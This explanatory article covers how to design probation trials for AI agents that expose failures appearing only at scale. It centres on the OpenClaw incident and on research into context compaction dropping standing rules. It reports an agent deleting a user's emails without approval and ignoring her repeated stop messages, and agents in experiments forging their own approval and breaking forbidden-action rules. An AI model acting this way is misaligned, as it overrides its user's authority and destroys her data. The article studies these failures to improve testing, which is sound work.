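# Designing Probation Periods That Expose AI Agents' Failures at Scale

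## Why a clean trial can say little about full use

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, databases or code, over many steps. People and organisations usually start an agent on something small, watch what it does, and give it more control if the results are good. This first phase is a trial, much like a new employee's probation period. But some failures can occur only with a long task, a large batch, a high rate of requests or several tasks in parallel, so an agent with such a fault can pass a small trial every time.

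### The inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. It had done well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox, and Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that it gained her trust by handling this unimportant mail. She then pointed it at her real inbox, asked what it would archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

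Yue published screenshots of the exchange, which Willison (2026), a software developer, describes on his blog. They show the agent running terminal commands to find and trash her mail. One command has the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asks what is going on. Over the next three minutes she writes "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything", and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent keeps running commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old is gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes there.

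Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message in which the agent later said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

### Harness, context window and compaction

Yue's explanation of the failure depends on how an agent keeps track of its task. The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, repeatedly sends the model the conversation so far, carries out any tool call the model writes and adds the result to the conversation. OpenClaw is a harness, and its users choose which company's model runs inside it. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.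 The same model may fail in different places if the harness or its settings change.

A model's context is the text it receives at each turn, and its context window is the most text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that every email the agent opens also goes into the context. A big inbox can therefore fill the window, while the user's instructions take up a line or two of it.

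When the window nears its limit, the harness performs compaction, replacing older context with a shorter version, usually a summary. According to *Compaction*, a page of OpenClaw's current documentation, OpenClaw summarises the older turns, saves the summary in the session's transcript and keeps recent messages intact. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it. With a window of 1,000,000 tokens, the process now starts at 750,000. An instruction from the beginning of the session is among the oldest text, so after compaction the model may see it only if the summary includes it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later. Yue's "don't action" was such a detail. It was a standing rule, an instruction that stays in force for the whole task, and it did nothing to help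 clear the inbox.

Yue said that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the compaction lost her instruction. The screenshots show the commands and her messages but not the compaction, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue. Two details fit her account less well. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her account, because her question restated the rule and a model can answer yes from the question alone. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, and that she told a commenter "Maybe I missed something". A leftover instruction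 of that kind could have pushed the agent towards acting.

Her explanation is still the most likely one. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reproduced the same failure in a laboratory inbox. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) documents frontier agents that still lose rules when their context is compacted, while their task scores barely change.

There is better evidence about why her stop messages failed. Within about two days, OpenClaw (2026) published release notes for a test version with a longer list of phrases that halt the agent. The additions include "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed. Presumably the harness had until then treated them as ordinary conversation. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told her that a plain "stop" would have worked. She had little reason to test which messages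 would stop the agent during the trial, because it had behaved well in the toy inbox for weeks.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, and that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, raised the case on the main stage of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Crawford asked how anyone can make sure that such systems are rigorously tested. But Yue had tested her system for weeks on the task she meant to give it.

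### Autonomy grows in steps, and so does scale

Granting an agent autonomy in steps usually follows some version of this sequence. First, the agent only lists the emails it would delete, and the user deletes them. Next, it deletes emails once the user approves. Then it deletes them without asking and gives the user a list of what it deleted. Finally, it acts alone, and the user checks only if something seems wrong.

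Ladders like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. It notes that the later SAE levels of driving automation became a reference point for regulation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well bounded.

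Yue told her agent to suggest and wait, which is the bottom step on all of these ladders, so by their measure she did not promote it. But she changed the amount of mail it handled. None of the ladders has a step for that, so someone who follows one faithfully can still move an agent into untested conditions.

The incident also shows how weakly a step's limits can be enforced. The agent had working commands for deleting mail, and only a sentence in its context restricted it to suggestions. If the harness had withheld the delete command until Yue approved, she would have been somewhat confused when the agent lost that sentence, but she would not have lost any email.

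A promotion, the decision that follows a trial, can move the agent up a step or widen its operating envelope, meaning the workload ranges in which the agent has been tested and may be used. Many promotions do both, even though nobody decided to widen the envelope.

### Rare failures and threshold failures

Call any quantity that grows between the trial and full use a scale variable, and write it *s*. It might be the number of emails in a task, the length of the context, the requests per minute or the number of tasks in parallel. Let *p(s)* be the probability that a single run at scale *s* ends in a given failure. The failure is scale-dependent if *p(s)* changes with *s*. If a trial consists of *n* independent runs, all at the same scale *s*, the chance that it shows no failure at all is

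(1 − *p(s)*)ⁿ

A trial can therefore come out clean for two quite different reasons: *n* was too small, or *s* was.

The first difference between a trial and full use is the number of runs. Suppose an agent misreads a sender's name and deletes the wrong email in one run out of 500 (*p* = 0.002), whatever the size of the inbox. A trial of 50 runs will miss this about 90% of the time, but over 5,000 runs of full use the user should expect around ten such deletions. This is a rare failure, meaning one that has a small chance of happening on every run and becomes likely only because there are many runs. A longer trial is the remedy, since 1,500 runs would reduce the chance of missing the failure to about 5%.

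Suppose that the harness compacts at 100,000 tokens and that an email takes up 500 tokens on average. Ignoring everything else in the context, compaction starts at about 200 emails. Below that number the standing rule is always in view, and for simplicity we assume the agent always obeys it, so *p(s)* = 0. From 200 emails upwards, let *p(s)* = 0.3, the rate of unauthorised deletion that Wang and colleagues measured after compaction. A trial on a toy inbox of 40 emails uses about 20,000 tokens per run. It will come out clean after 50 runs, 1,500 or any other number, because *p(s)* = 0 at that size. This is a threshold failure, which cannot occur, or hardly ever occurs, until a scale variable passes some value. Extending the trial at the same size adds only misplaced confidence.

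The chance that each trial shows no failure works out as follows.

| Trial | Rare failure (*p* = 0.002 at every size) | Threshold failure (*p* = 0 below 200 emails, 0.3 from there) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, 40 emails each | 90% | 100% |
| 1,500 runs, 40 emails each | 5% | 100% |
| 10 runs, 2,000 emails each | 98% | 3% |

Ten runs at full size nearly always catch the threshold failure but miss the rare one. Neither trial can replace the other, so a designer with a fixed budget has to divide it between them. The designer can use statistics to calculate how tightly a given number of clean runs bounds *p(s)*, but only at the scales tested.

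Real failures are less clear-cut than these two, and some become more likely gradually as tasks get longer. Goldman quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, saying that a system which is 95% accurate on each step "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If the steps are independent and the agent never corrects itself, a task of *s* steps fails with probability *p(s)* = 1 − 0.95ˢ, which is about 14% at three steps and 64% at twenty. The 5% error rate is illustrative and would be far too pessimistic for the agents of late 2026, some of which work on a single task for hours. A gradual failure is easier to test for than a threshold failure, because it already shows up in short tasks and testers can project its rate to longer ones.

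A failure can also be both rare and limited to full-size runs. If an agent lost the rule at compaction but then deleted mail in only one such run out of 500, ten full-size runs would probably not reveal the failure. The trial would need many more full-size runs to catch it.

Thresholds also change with the model and the harness. In the example above, a harness that compacts at 750,000 tokens raises the threshold from 200 emails to 1,500, which may be enough for one user's inbox but not another's. An update to the model or the harness can also lower the threshold, so that the agent starts failing on a workload it used to handle safely.

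### Why trials are small, and what they do show

Yue's toy inbox was small and unimportant, two properties that tend to occur together. The obvious way to limit the damage an agent can do is to limit the number of things it can touch. Somebody also has to check the results, often by hand, which is easier with a short list. Test accounts start out empty, and few people bother to fill one with ten years of correspondence. People who set out to make a test low-risk therefore tend to make it small too, without deciding to.

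A task can be large in scale without being risky, though. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, gave Goldman the example of an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and brings back interesting tidbits, where an error would do almost no harm. Yue's agent could have been tested at full scale on a complete copy of the real inbox. It would have met the same volume of mail, and compaction would still have happened, but the deletions would have affected only the copy.

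A small trial is still worth running first. It shows whether the tools are connected properly, so that the agent can log in, search, and get back results it can use. It also shows whether the agent has understood the task, for instance whether its idea of a disposable email matches the user's, and whether it has basic competence, which takes only a few runs to check. Anthropic's engineers recommend starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which small samples can detect, but mature agents need bigger and harder tests.

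Yue's weeks with the toy inbox did show that her agent would follow the rule while it could see the rule. If it had deleted mail there, she would have learned that it was unfit for the real inbox while losing almost nothing important.

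## Measuring how full use will differ from the trial

Designing a trial starts with a list of scale variables and numbers for each. If Yue had made such a list, she would have seen the sizes of her real inbox and the toy one side by side before she gave the agent access.

### The inventory

Ten variables cover most agents that work through tools, though some tasks will need others. Each variable needs a trial value, plus a typical value and an extreme value for full use. The extreme is the 99th percentile, which only one task in a hundred exceeds, or the maximum if someone can find it.

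| Variable | Trial value | Typical value in full use | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per task | Count them in the test account | Median count across real accounts | The largest real account |
| Tokens per item | Count tokens in the test items | Median of a random sample of real items | The longest threads and attachments |
| Run length | Model calls and minutes in the harness log | Trial calls per item × typical number of items | A run on a copy of the largest account |
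| Compactions | Count them in the harness log | Total tokens ÷ tokens freed each time | The same sum for the largest account |
| Requests per minute | Busiest minute in the tool logs | Expected requests ÷ minutes of work | The busiest hour of the week, plus retries |
| Parallel tasks | Usually one | Tasks started per hour × hours per task | Every user starting at once |
| Number of agents | Usually one | The rollout plan, plus any helper agents | The most the harness will start |
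| Accounts touched | Accounts opened in the trial | Accounts the task needs | Every account the login can open |
| Money or records at risk | Value of the test data | What a typical run changes | All that the agent could change before someone stops it |
| Actions per reviewer | Actions ÷ reviewers | Expected daily actions ÷ reviewers | The busiest day with one reviewer away |

Several of these values follow from others. The estimate for parallel tasks comes from Little's law, a result from queueing theory. The average number of tasks in progress equals the rate at which they start times their average duration. If users start six tasks an hour and each lasts two minutes, 0.2 tasks are in progress on average. If each lasts 70 minutes, the average is seven. Bigger tasks take longer, so more of them run in parallel even if users start them at the same rate.

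The measurements should include the number of compactions, because *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that more rules are lost as that number grows. They should also include the total money at risk as well as the limit per action, since an agent that may refund up to $50 at a time can still pay out $50,000 in a thousand refunds. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, requires deployment decisions to cover concurrent actions and total exposure.

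The last row concerns the people who oversee the agents. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. They ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number depends on the task, so a designer has to measure it.

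### Why the extreme matters more than the mean

Some agent sessions are far longer than most. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft 365 products. The median session of the research agent had 13 model calls, and the 99th percentile was 160. For the coding agent, the median was 14 logged events, mostly tool executions, and the 99th percentile was 963, almost 70 times as many. The first few calls of a session are also unlike later ones. In the research agent, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 by the thirtieth.

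An average can be below a threshold that individual values exceed. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured several agent configurations on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Mean context was between 69,000 and 80,000 tokens, but the maxima were between 146,000 and 166,000. If the harness compacts at 102,000 tokens, a designer who has only the mean will wrongly conclude that compaction never happens.

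Take a threshold failure that occurs with probability *p* in tasks larger than *s\**. Let *S* be the size of a randomly chosen task in full use. Over *N* tasks, the expected number of failures is

*N* × P(*S* > *s\**) × *p*

The mean of *S* does not appear in this formula. With 5,000 tasks, 1% of them above the threshold and *p* = 0.3, the expected number of failures is 15, even though the average task is safe. These failures will occur on the largest tasks, where the agent can usually do the most damage.

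Sorting the real accounts by size and looking at the largest is usually a quicker way to find the extreme than random sampling. A random sample of 50 real tasks has a 61% chance of including none above the 99th percentile, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. When the stakes are high, the maximum is also a safer figure to use than the 99th percentile, since about 50 of every 5,000 tasks will be above the 99th percentile.

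### Finding the hard limits

Many thresholds are fixed numbers in software, which a designer can look up before running anything.

The compaction trigger differs between harnesses. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* page listed a default trigger of 150,000 tokens for its API and a minimum of 50,000. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, compacts at 90% of the context window by default, according to its own *Compaction* page. The trigger may also be in the developer's own code, because Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends that the application request each compaction. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns the compacted context encrypted, so testers can't read it to check whether a standing rule is still there and have to watch what the agent does.

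Quotas restrict how fast an agent can use its tools. Google gives each user of its Gmail API 6,000 quota units a minute, and reading one message uses 20, so an agent can read at most 300 messages a minute. A trial with 150 messages fits within one minute's quota, but reading 20,000 messages takes at least 67 minutes, and an agent that tries to go faster will keep getting errors. The quota does little to limit damage, though, because deleting a whole batch of messages uses only 50 units.

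An agent shares some limits with other programs. Google's *Resolve errors* explains that all of a user's mail programs share one daily sending limit, so an agent can use up its owner's allowance. Errors may start several minutes after the user passes the limit, so a short test may end before they appear.

Page size matters because most tools return long lists in pieces. Google's *Method* page for listing messages gives a default of 100 per page and a maximum of 500, with a marker for requesting the next page. A tool that ignores the marker will find every message in a test inbox of 80, but only the first 100 in a larger, real one.

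The model's provider sets limits too. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a short burst can exceed it even if the total for the minute stays under 60. Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 on its Start tier. Once an organisation reaches the cap, its requests, including automatic retries, fail until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit. If tidying one mailbox costs $15, the cap stops the work partway through the 34th mailbox, a failure that a ten-cent trial would not reveal.

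Timeouts are harder to find because the tool, the harness and the login may each have their own. If a tool times out after 30 seconds, a search that takes two seconds in a small account and 90 seconds in a large one fails only in the large one.

The lowest limit in the chain determines how many agents can run at once. An agent that reads 300 messages a minute, at 500 tokens each, takes in 150,000 new tokens a minute. Gmail's quota for a whole project is enough for 200 such agents. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for its Fable 5 models is 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute for the whole organisation, which is enough for only three.

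### The Cloudflare outage

A limit can be far above current use and still cause a failure. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, failed to deliver much of that traffic for about three hours. According to its post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), machines across the network regularly load a file of "features", the traits a machine learning model uses to tell bots from people. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software's limit was 200.

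At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in a database. The query that builds the file then returned duplicate rows, the file grew past 200 features, and the software that routes traffic crashed. Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the exact growth remains unclear.

The file more than tripled in a single step, reaching its limit after a change to a different system. A projection based on gradual growth would have shown plenty of room. The same could happen to an agent if an email provider began returning whole threads instead of single messages. Tokens per item would jump suddenly, and the harness would start compacting on mailboxes that had always fitted into the context window.

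The newer version of Cloudflare's routing software returned errors at the limit. The older version kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. An inventory should therefore record what happens beyond each limit, and a wrong answer given without warning deserves more testing than an error message. The timing of a test also matters. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated every few minutes. A single check after the change could easily have passed.

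Cloudflare's planned fixes include checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. The equivalent for an agent is a harness that checks the size of every tool result before adding it to the context.

### A mailbox of 20,000 messages

In a hypothetical example, a company wants an agent to tidy the mailboxes of its 40 employees after a trial in a test account with 150 messages. A typical mailbox has 20,000 messages, and the largest has 120,000. Messages average 500 tokens. The context window is 128,000 tokens, and the harness compacts at 80% of that, or about 102,000 tokens, which is close to the trigger Wang and colleagues used in their inbox experiment.

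If about 7,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and summary remain after each compaction, each one frees about 95,000 tokens, enough for another 190 messages. The number of compactions is as follows.

- **Trial:** 7,000 + 150 × 500 = 82,000 tokens, which is below the trigger, so there are none.
- **Typical mailbox:** 20,000 × 500 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 105.
- **Largest mailbox:** 120,000 × 500 ÷ 95,000 ≈ 630.

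Forty more messages in the test account would have been enough to trigger a compaction.

Changing the assumptions would change these figures, but there would still be no compactions in the trial and many in full use. At about 340 tokens per email, the average in Wang and colleagues' inbox, a typical mailbox would cause roughly 70 compactions. A harness that compacts at 750,000 tokens would still do so about 13 times.

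Wang and colleagues compacted the context only once in each session, so their 30% rate of unauthorised deletion is a poor guide to the rate after 105 compactions. If each summary independently had a 99% chance of keeping the standing rule, the rule would have only a 35% chance of remaining after all 105.

### Stakes and reversibility

Designers can't test every variable equally hard, and the variable that grows most isn't always the most important. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by a nonprofit coalition, bases the amount of monitoring an agent needs on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and what its architecture allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. It counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. These criteria work just as well for deciding how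 to allocate tests. Tomašev and colleagues add verifiability, which is how much effort and expense it takes to check a result. A failure that the owner would notice at once needs less testing than one that could go unnoticed for months.

An action that can be undone in a trial may not be reversible at full scale. Gmail's API can restore a message from the trash but can't undo a permanent deletion. After a small trial, the owner can pick out ten wrongly trashed messages by hand. After a full run, the trash may hold 10,000 messages that the agent put there, mixed with others that the owner threw away on purpose. Without a record of which messages the agent trashed, the owner can no longer undo its mistakes.

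The company should run many tests at the extreme value of any variable that could cause serious, hard-to-undo failures. One run at a typical value may be enough if the failures would be minor and reversible. When testing a high-stakes variable would cost too much, the company can lower the stakes instead, for example by giving the agent no command for permanent deletion.

### The coverage table

For the company's mailbox agent, the table might look like this. The Gmail and Anthropic limits are real, and the other figures are illustrative.

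| Variable | Trial range | Full-use range | Known limit | Harm if it fails | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per task | 150 | 20,000 to 120,000 | 100 per page by default | Low: missed mail stays where it is | One run on a full copy, comparing counts |
| Tokens per message | Up to 2,000 | 500 to 60,000 | Compaction at 102,000 | Low | Add the longest real threads to the test account |
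| Compactions | 0 | 105 to 630 | Compaction at 102,000 | High: deletion without approval | Many runs on full copies with a working delete command |
| Run length | 5 minutes | 67 minutes to 7 hours | Login expires after 60 minutes | Medium: work stops halfway | One run on a copy of the largest mailbox |
| Reads per minute | 150 | 300 | 6,000 quota units | Medium: skipped messages | Two hours at the quota |
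| Parallel tasks, one agent each | 1 | 7 to 40 | 3 at full reading speed | Medium | Start 40 at once on copies |
| Accounts one agent can open | 1 | 1 to 40 | Permissions of the login | High: exposes private mail | Try to open another employee's mailbox |
| Messages at risk per mailbox | 150 test messages | 20,000 to 120,000 | Trash empties after 30 days | High | Restore 10,000 messages in a copy |
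| Proposed deletions per reviewer | 75 | 10,000 to 60,000 | 28 hours of checking for 10,000, at 10 seconds each | High: errors get approved | Hide known errors in a full-length list |
| Model cost per month | 10 cents | $600 or more | $500 spending cap | Medium: work stops until next month | None; raise the cap first |

The operating envelope starts as the trial column. Each test the agent passes widens one row to the value tested. If the company decides a run on the largest mailbox is too expensive, that mailbox stays outside the envelope.

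Agents that pass a separate test for each row may still fail when the values are combined. One agent may handle 20,000 messages, and 40 agents may handle 150 messages each, but neither result shows that 40 agents can handle 20,000 messages each. At least one test should therefore combine the values that will occur together in full use.

The idea of an envelope comes from older engineering fields. Developers of automated vehicles define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending this concept to AI systems, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies it to financial agents, with 52 candidate use cases so far. The financial domains specify the kind of work, the data, the customers and the jurisdiction, but an envelope for an agent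 also needs quantities.

Under the financial framework, an agent should also recognise when it is outside its domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. This is a useful second defence, but an agent that has lost its instructions may have lost the limits too. The harness can count the messages before a task starts and refuse the task if there are too many, regardless of what the model has retained.

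### Variables that nobody listed

A table like this includes only the variables someone thought of, so it may omit the most dangerous one. Conventional software has many examples. *Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (Zhu, Ayinmode and colleagues, 2026) examines 444 faults that appear only at large scale, from ten widely used systems. In one of them, a routine that logs the status of machines being retired ran out of memory and crashed the system when 2,000 or more machines were being retired at once, a variable few designers would have listed.

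Incident reviews are a partial remedy. After each incident, the designer can ask which quantity was larger than before and add it to the inventory. Zhu and colleagues did this on a large scale, and their categories work as a checklist. Data volume accounted for 176 of the faults, load for 154, the number of machines for 98, and the number of simultaneous failures for 16. The ten variables above don't include an equivalent of the last category, such as the number of tools that might fail at the same time. The proportions may be different for agents, since the faults all come from conventional software.

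Logs of real use can also show what a trial left out. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled experiments with 178,799 production sessions from a single day. The production sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. The experiments missed this because they ran each task straight through. In Arya and colleagues' data, the longest pause in a research session was 7.9 days. The list should therefore include waiting time for any agent that pauses for approval, since the mailbox may have changed by the time the owner answers. Before a first release there are no agent logs, but records of how people do the work now can show volumes, peak hours and unusually large cases. They cannot reveal a sudden change like Cloudflare's.

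The most general remedy is to raise all the variables together by running the agent on a full copy of the largest real account, with the real harness and tools. Anything that grows with the size of the account then grows in the test, even if nobody has identified it. If the agent fails, the designer can go back to the small account and raise one variable at a time until the failure returns, or pairs of variables if no single one reproduces it. The method misses whatever the copy leaves out, such as other teams using the same quota or an owner who takes a week to reply.

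## Testing what the agent remembers when its context overflows

The mailbox company's trial caused no compactions, but a typical mailbox would cause about 105. The company can test the effect of compaction without processing 20,000 messages every time, because most harnesses let a tester choose when compaction starts.

### How compaction works

The trigger is a simple comparison. Let ℓ(*H*) be the length of the history *H* in tokens, *L* the context window, and *α* a fraction that the harness sets. Compaction starts when

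ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*

Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default compaction threshold of 90% of the context window for its agents, while Nous Research's open-source Hermes Agent uses 50%. With a 200,000-token window, Docker's harness would compact at 180,000 tokens and Hermes Agent at 100,000.

At that point the harness asks a model for a summary, replaces the older messages with it, and has the agent continue. The summary usually comes from the model doing the task, although some harnesses can use a cheaper one. At the next compaction, the model summarises the first summary and everything after it. If the first summary left out a rule, later summaries can't restore it unless somebody has repeated it.

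In tests by Wang and colleagues, summarizing shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, and summaries of longer histories were hardly longer. One model, using the same prompt, summarized 10,000 tokens in 533 and 100,000 tokens in 631.

The prompt partly determines what goes into the summary. In one published prompt, Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." OpenClaw's prompt has seven headings, one of them for constraints and preferences. Both prompts are meant to produce a summary that lets the agent continue its task. An agent that is looking for old newsletters has to know that to continue, but it can continue without knowing that it must not delete them yet. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* offers the hypothesis that rules disappear first because the agent needs them only to continue correctly.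 An agent can also work out much of its progress from its files, but a rule that the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on Yue's incident. The inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, most of them from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, and had working tools to list, read and delete mail. Its instructions were to go through the whole inbox, suggest deletions, and not act until told to. Whenever it paused, a script told it to keep going but never approved a deletion. The harness compacted the context once, at 100,000 tokens, using OpenClaw's prompt.

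The researchers ran 20 sessions to the point of compaction, then continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Go on", which gave 100 sessions. None contained a deletion before compaction, and 30 did afterwards. When the script repeated the rule in its first message after compaction, 13 sessions contained a deletion.

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because five sessions share each summary, so the 25 sessions come from only five summaries.

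The 13 failures after a reminder are a separate problem. In one, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How often a summary keeps a rule

The same team's test suite, ConPACT, covers 15 rules, including a ban on opening a confidential folder and a preference for metric units. The researchers inserted each rule into 150 long histories, 50 each of chats that wander between topics, sessions with many tool calls, and research tasks. They compacted the histories and had a judge model check whether the summary still contained the rule. On average, 17% of the rules survived.

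Results varied widely around that average. The best setup with an open-weight model kept 36% of rules in the tool sessions and none in the chats. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with the same prompt and histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% in the research tasks, which contain very few user messages, and 7% in the chats, which contain hundreds. A good result in one kind of session is therefore weak evidence of a good result in another, even with the same model and prompt.

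Summaries of longer histories lost more rules. In the tool sessions, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept up to about 90% of rules. At 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight setup kept 36% of rules from the first user message, as noted above, 57% from the middle of the history, and 80% from the last message before compaction. People usually give standing rules at the start, where retention was lowest. Calling the rule an important constraint raised retention from 24% to 38%. Repeating it also helped, but repetitions beyond about 30 added little.

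### The summariser and the acting model

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents do this, using a benchmark of nine tasks called ConstraintRot. In each task, the agent receives a rule early on, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, it receives a request whose obvious completion would break the rule. A program checks the resulting tool call, for example the recipient's address, so the grading does not rely on a judge model. Chen ran each of seven models 27 times under each condition.

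No model broke the rule while it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Without the rule, they took the action it forbids 47% of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Chen then sorted compacted runs by whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it did and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't, almost the same as the 37% in the inbox experiment. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, GLM-5.1 never broke it.

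In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. Each cell in the table gives the share of 15 runs that had a violation.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three models did well with GLM's summaries, but GLM did badly with summaries from the other two. Chen concludes that the summariser, rather than the agent, causes the failure. This is slightly too strong, since Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. The summariser still matters most here, so a company that switches to a cheaper one should repeat the test even if the acting model stays the same.

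The 30% depends on Chen's settings. The summaries had a tight word limit, and when Chen relaxed it from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. However, the short histories made the test easier. The uncompacted context that Chen used to rule out an effect of length had only 5,900 tokens, and ConPACT found that rules are much more likely to disappear from long histories.

The effect of compaction also depended on the type of rule. Violations of company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms rose by only 6. No model disclosed a customer's social security number more often after compaction, because models tend to refuse to do that even without a rule. A tester who tries only obviously dangerous requests will therefore miss most of the violations that compaction causes.

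How the rule reaches the agent also matters. In a test with three models, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule came in a user message, 45 when it came from the agent's memory, and 33 when it came in a tool result. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which contains the developer's instructions and comes before the conversation. Many harnesses do not compact the system message.

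### Why a good task score hides the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested stronger models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding existing programs from scratch. It used OpenCode, a coding harness, and varied the context length that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest trigger and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers at the higher triggers but 0.38 at the lowest.

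This is good news about the quality of the two newer models' work. However, the program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The prompt for the summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65.

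GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, and it dropped all three in 80% of its summaries. GPT-5.4 dropped an average of 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 and never lost all three. At the lowest trigger, the two GPT models compacted three to six times as often as Opus, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries. The differences between models may therefore account for part of the rise over a run.

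Task scores don't show this loss because they measure whether the finished program works. The agent can reread its code after a compaction and carry on, and forgetting that it isn't allowed to use the internet won't lower its score. It is unknown whether the lost rules led to cheating, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction. The evidence that lost rules lead to forbidden actions comes from Wang and colleagues and from Chen.

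The losses were milder in real sessions. The study identified 269 constraints that users had set in 44 sessions with a coding agent, then checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge model. They omitted only 6% of the descriptions of features to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the limits on what the agent could touch.

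The 81% and ConPACT's 17% are compatible. Many of the real constraints described the product itself, which any useful summary has to mention, while most of ConPACT's rules were unrelated to the surrounding task. The real sessions also used a different harness and different models. The losses of 36% and 37% are the relevant figures for a trial, because most standing rules limit what an agent may do or how it may work.

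### When the rule is still there

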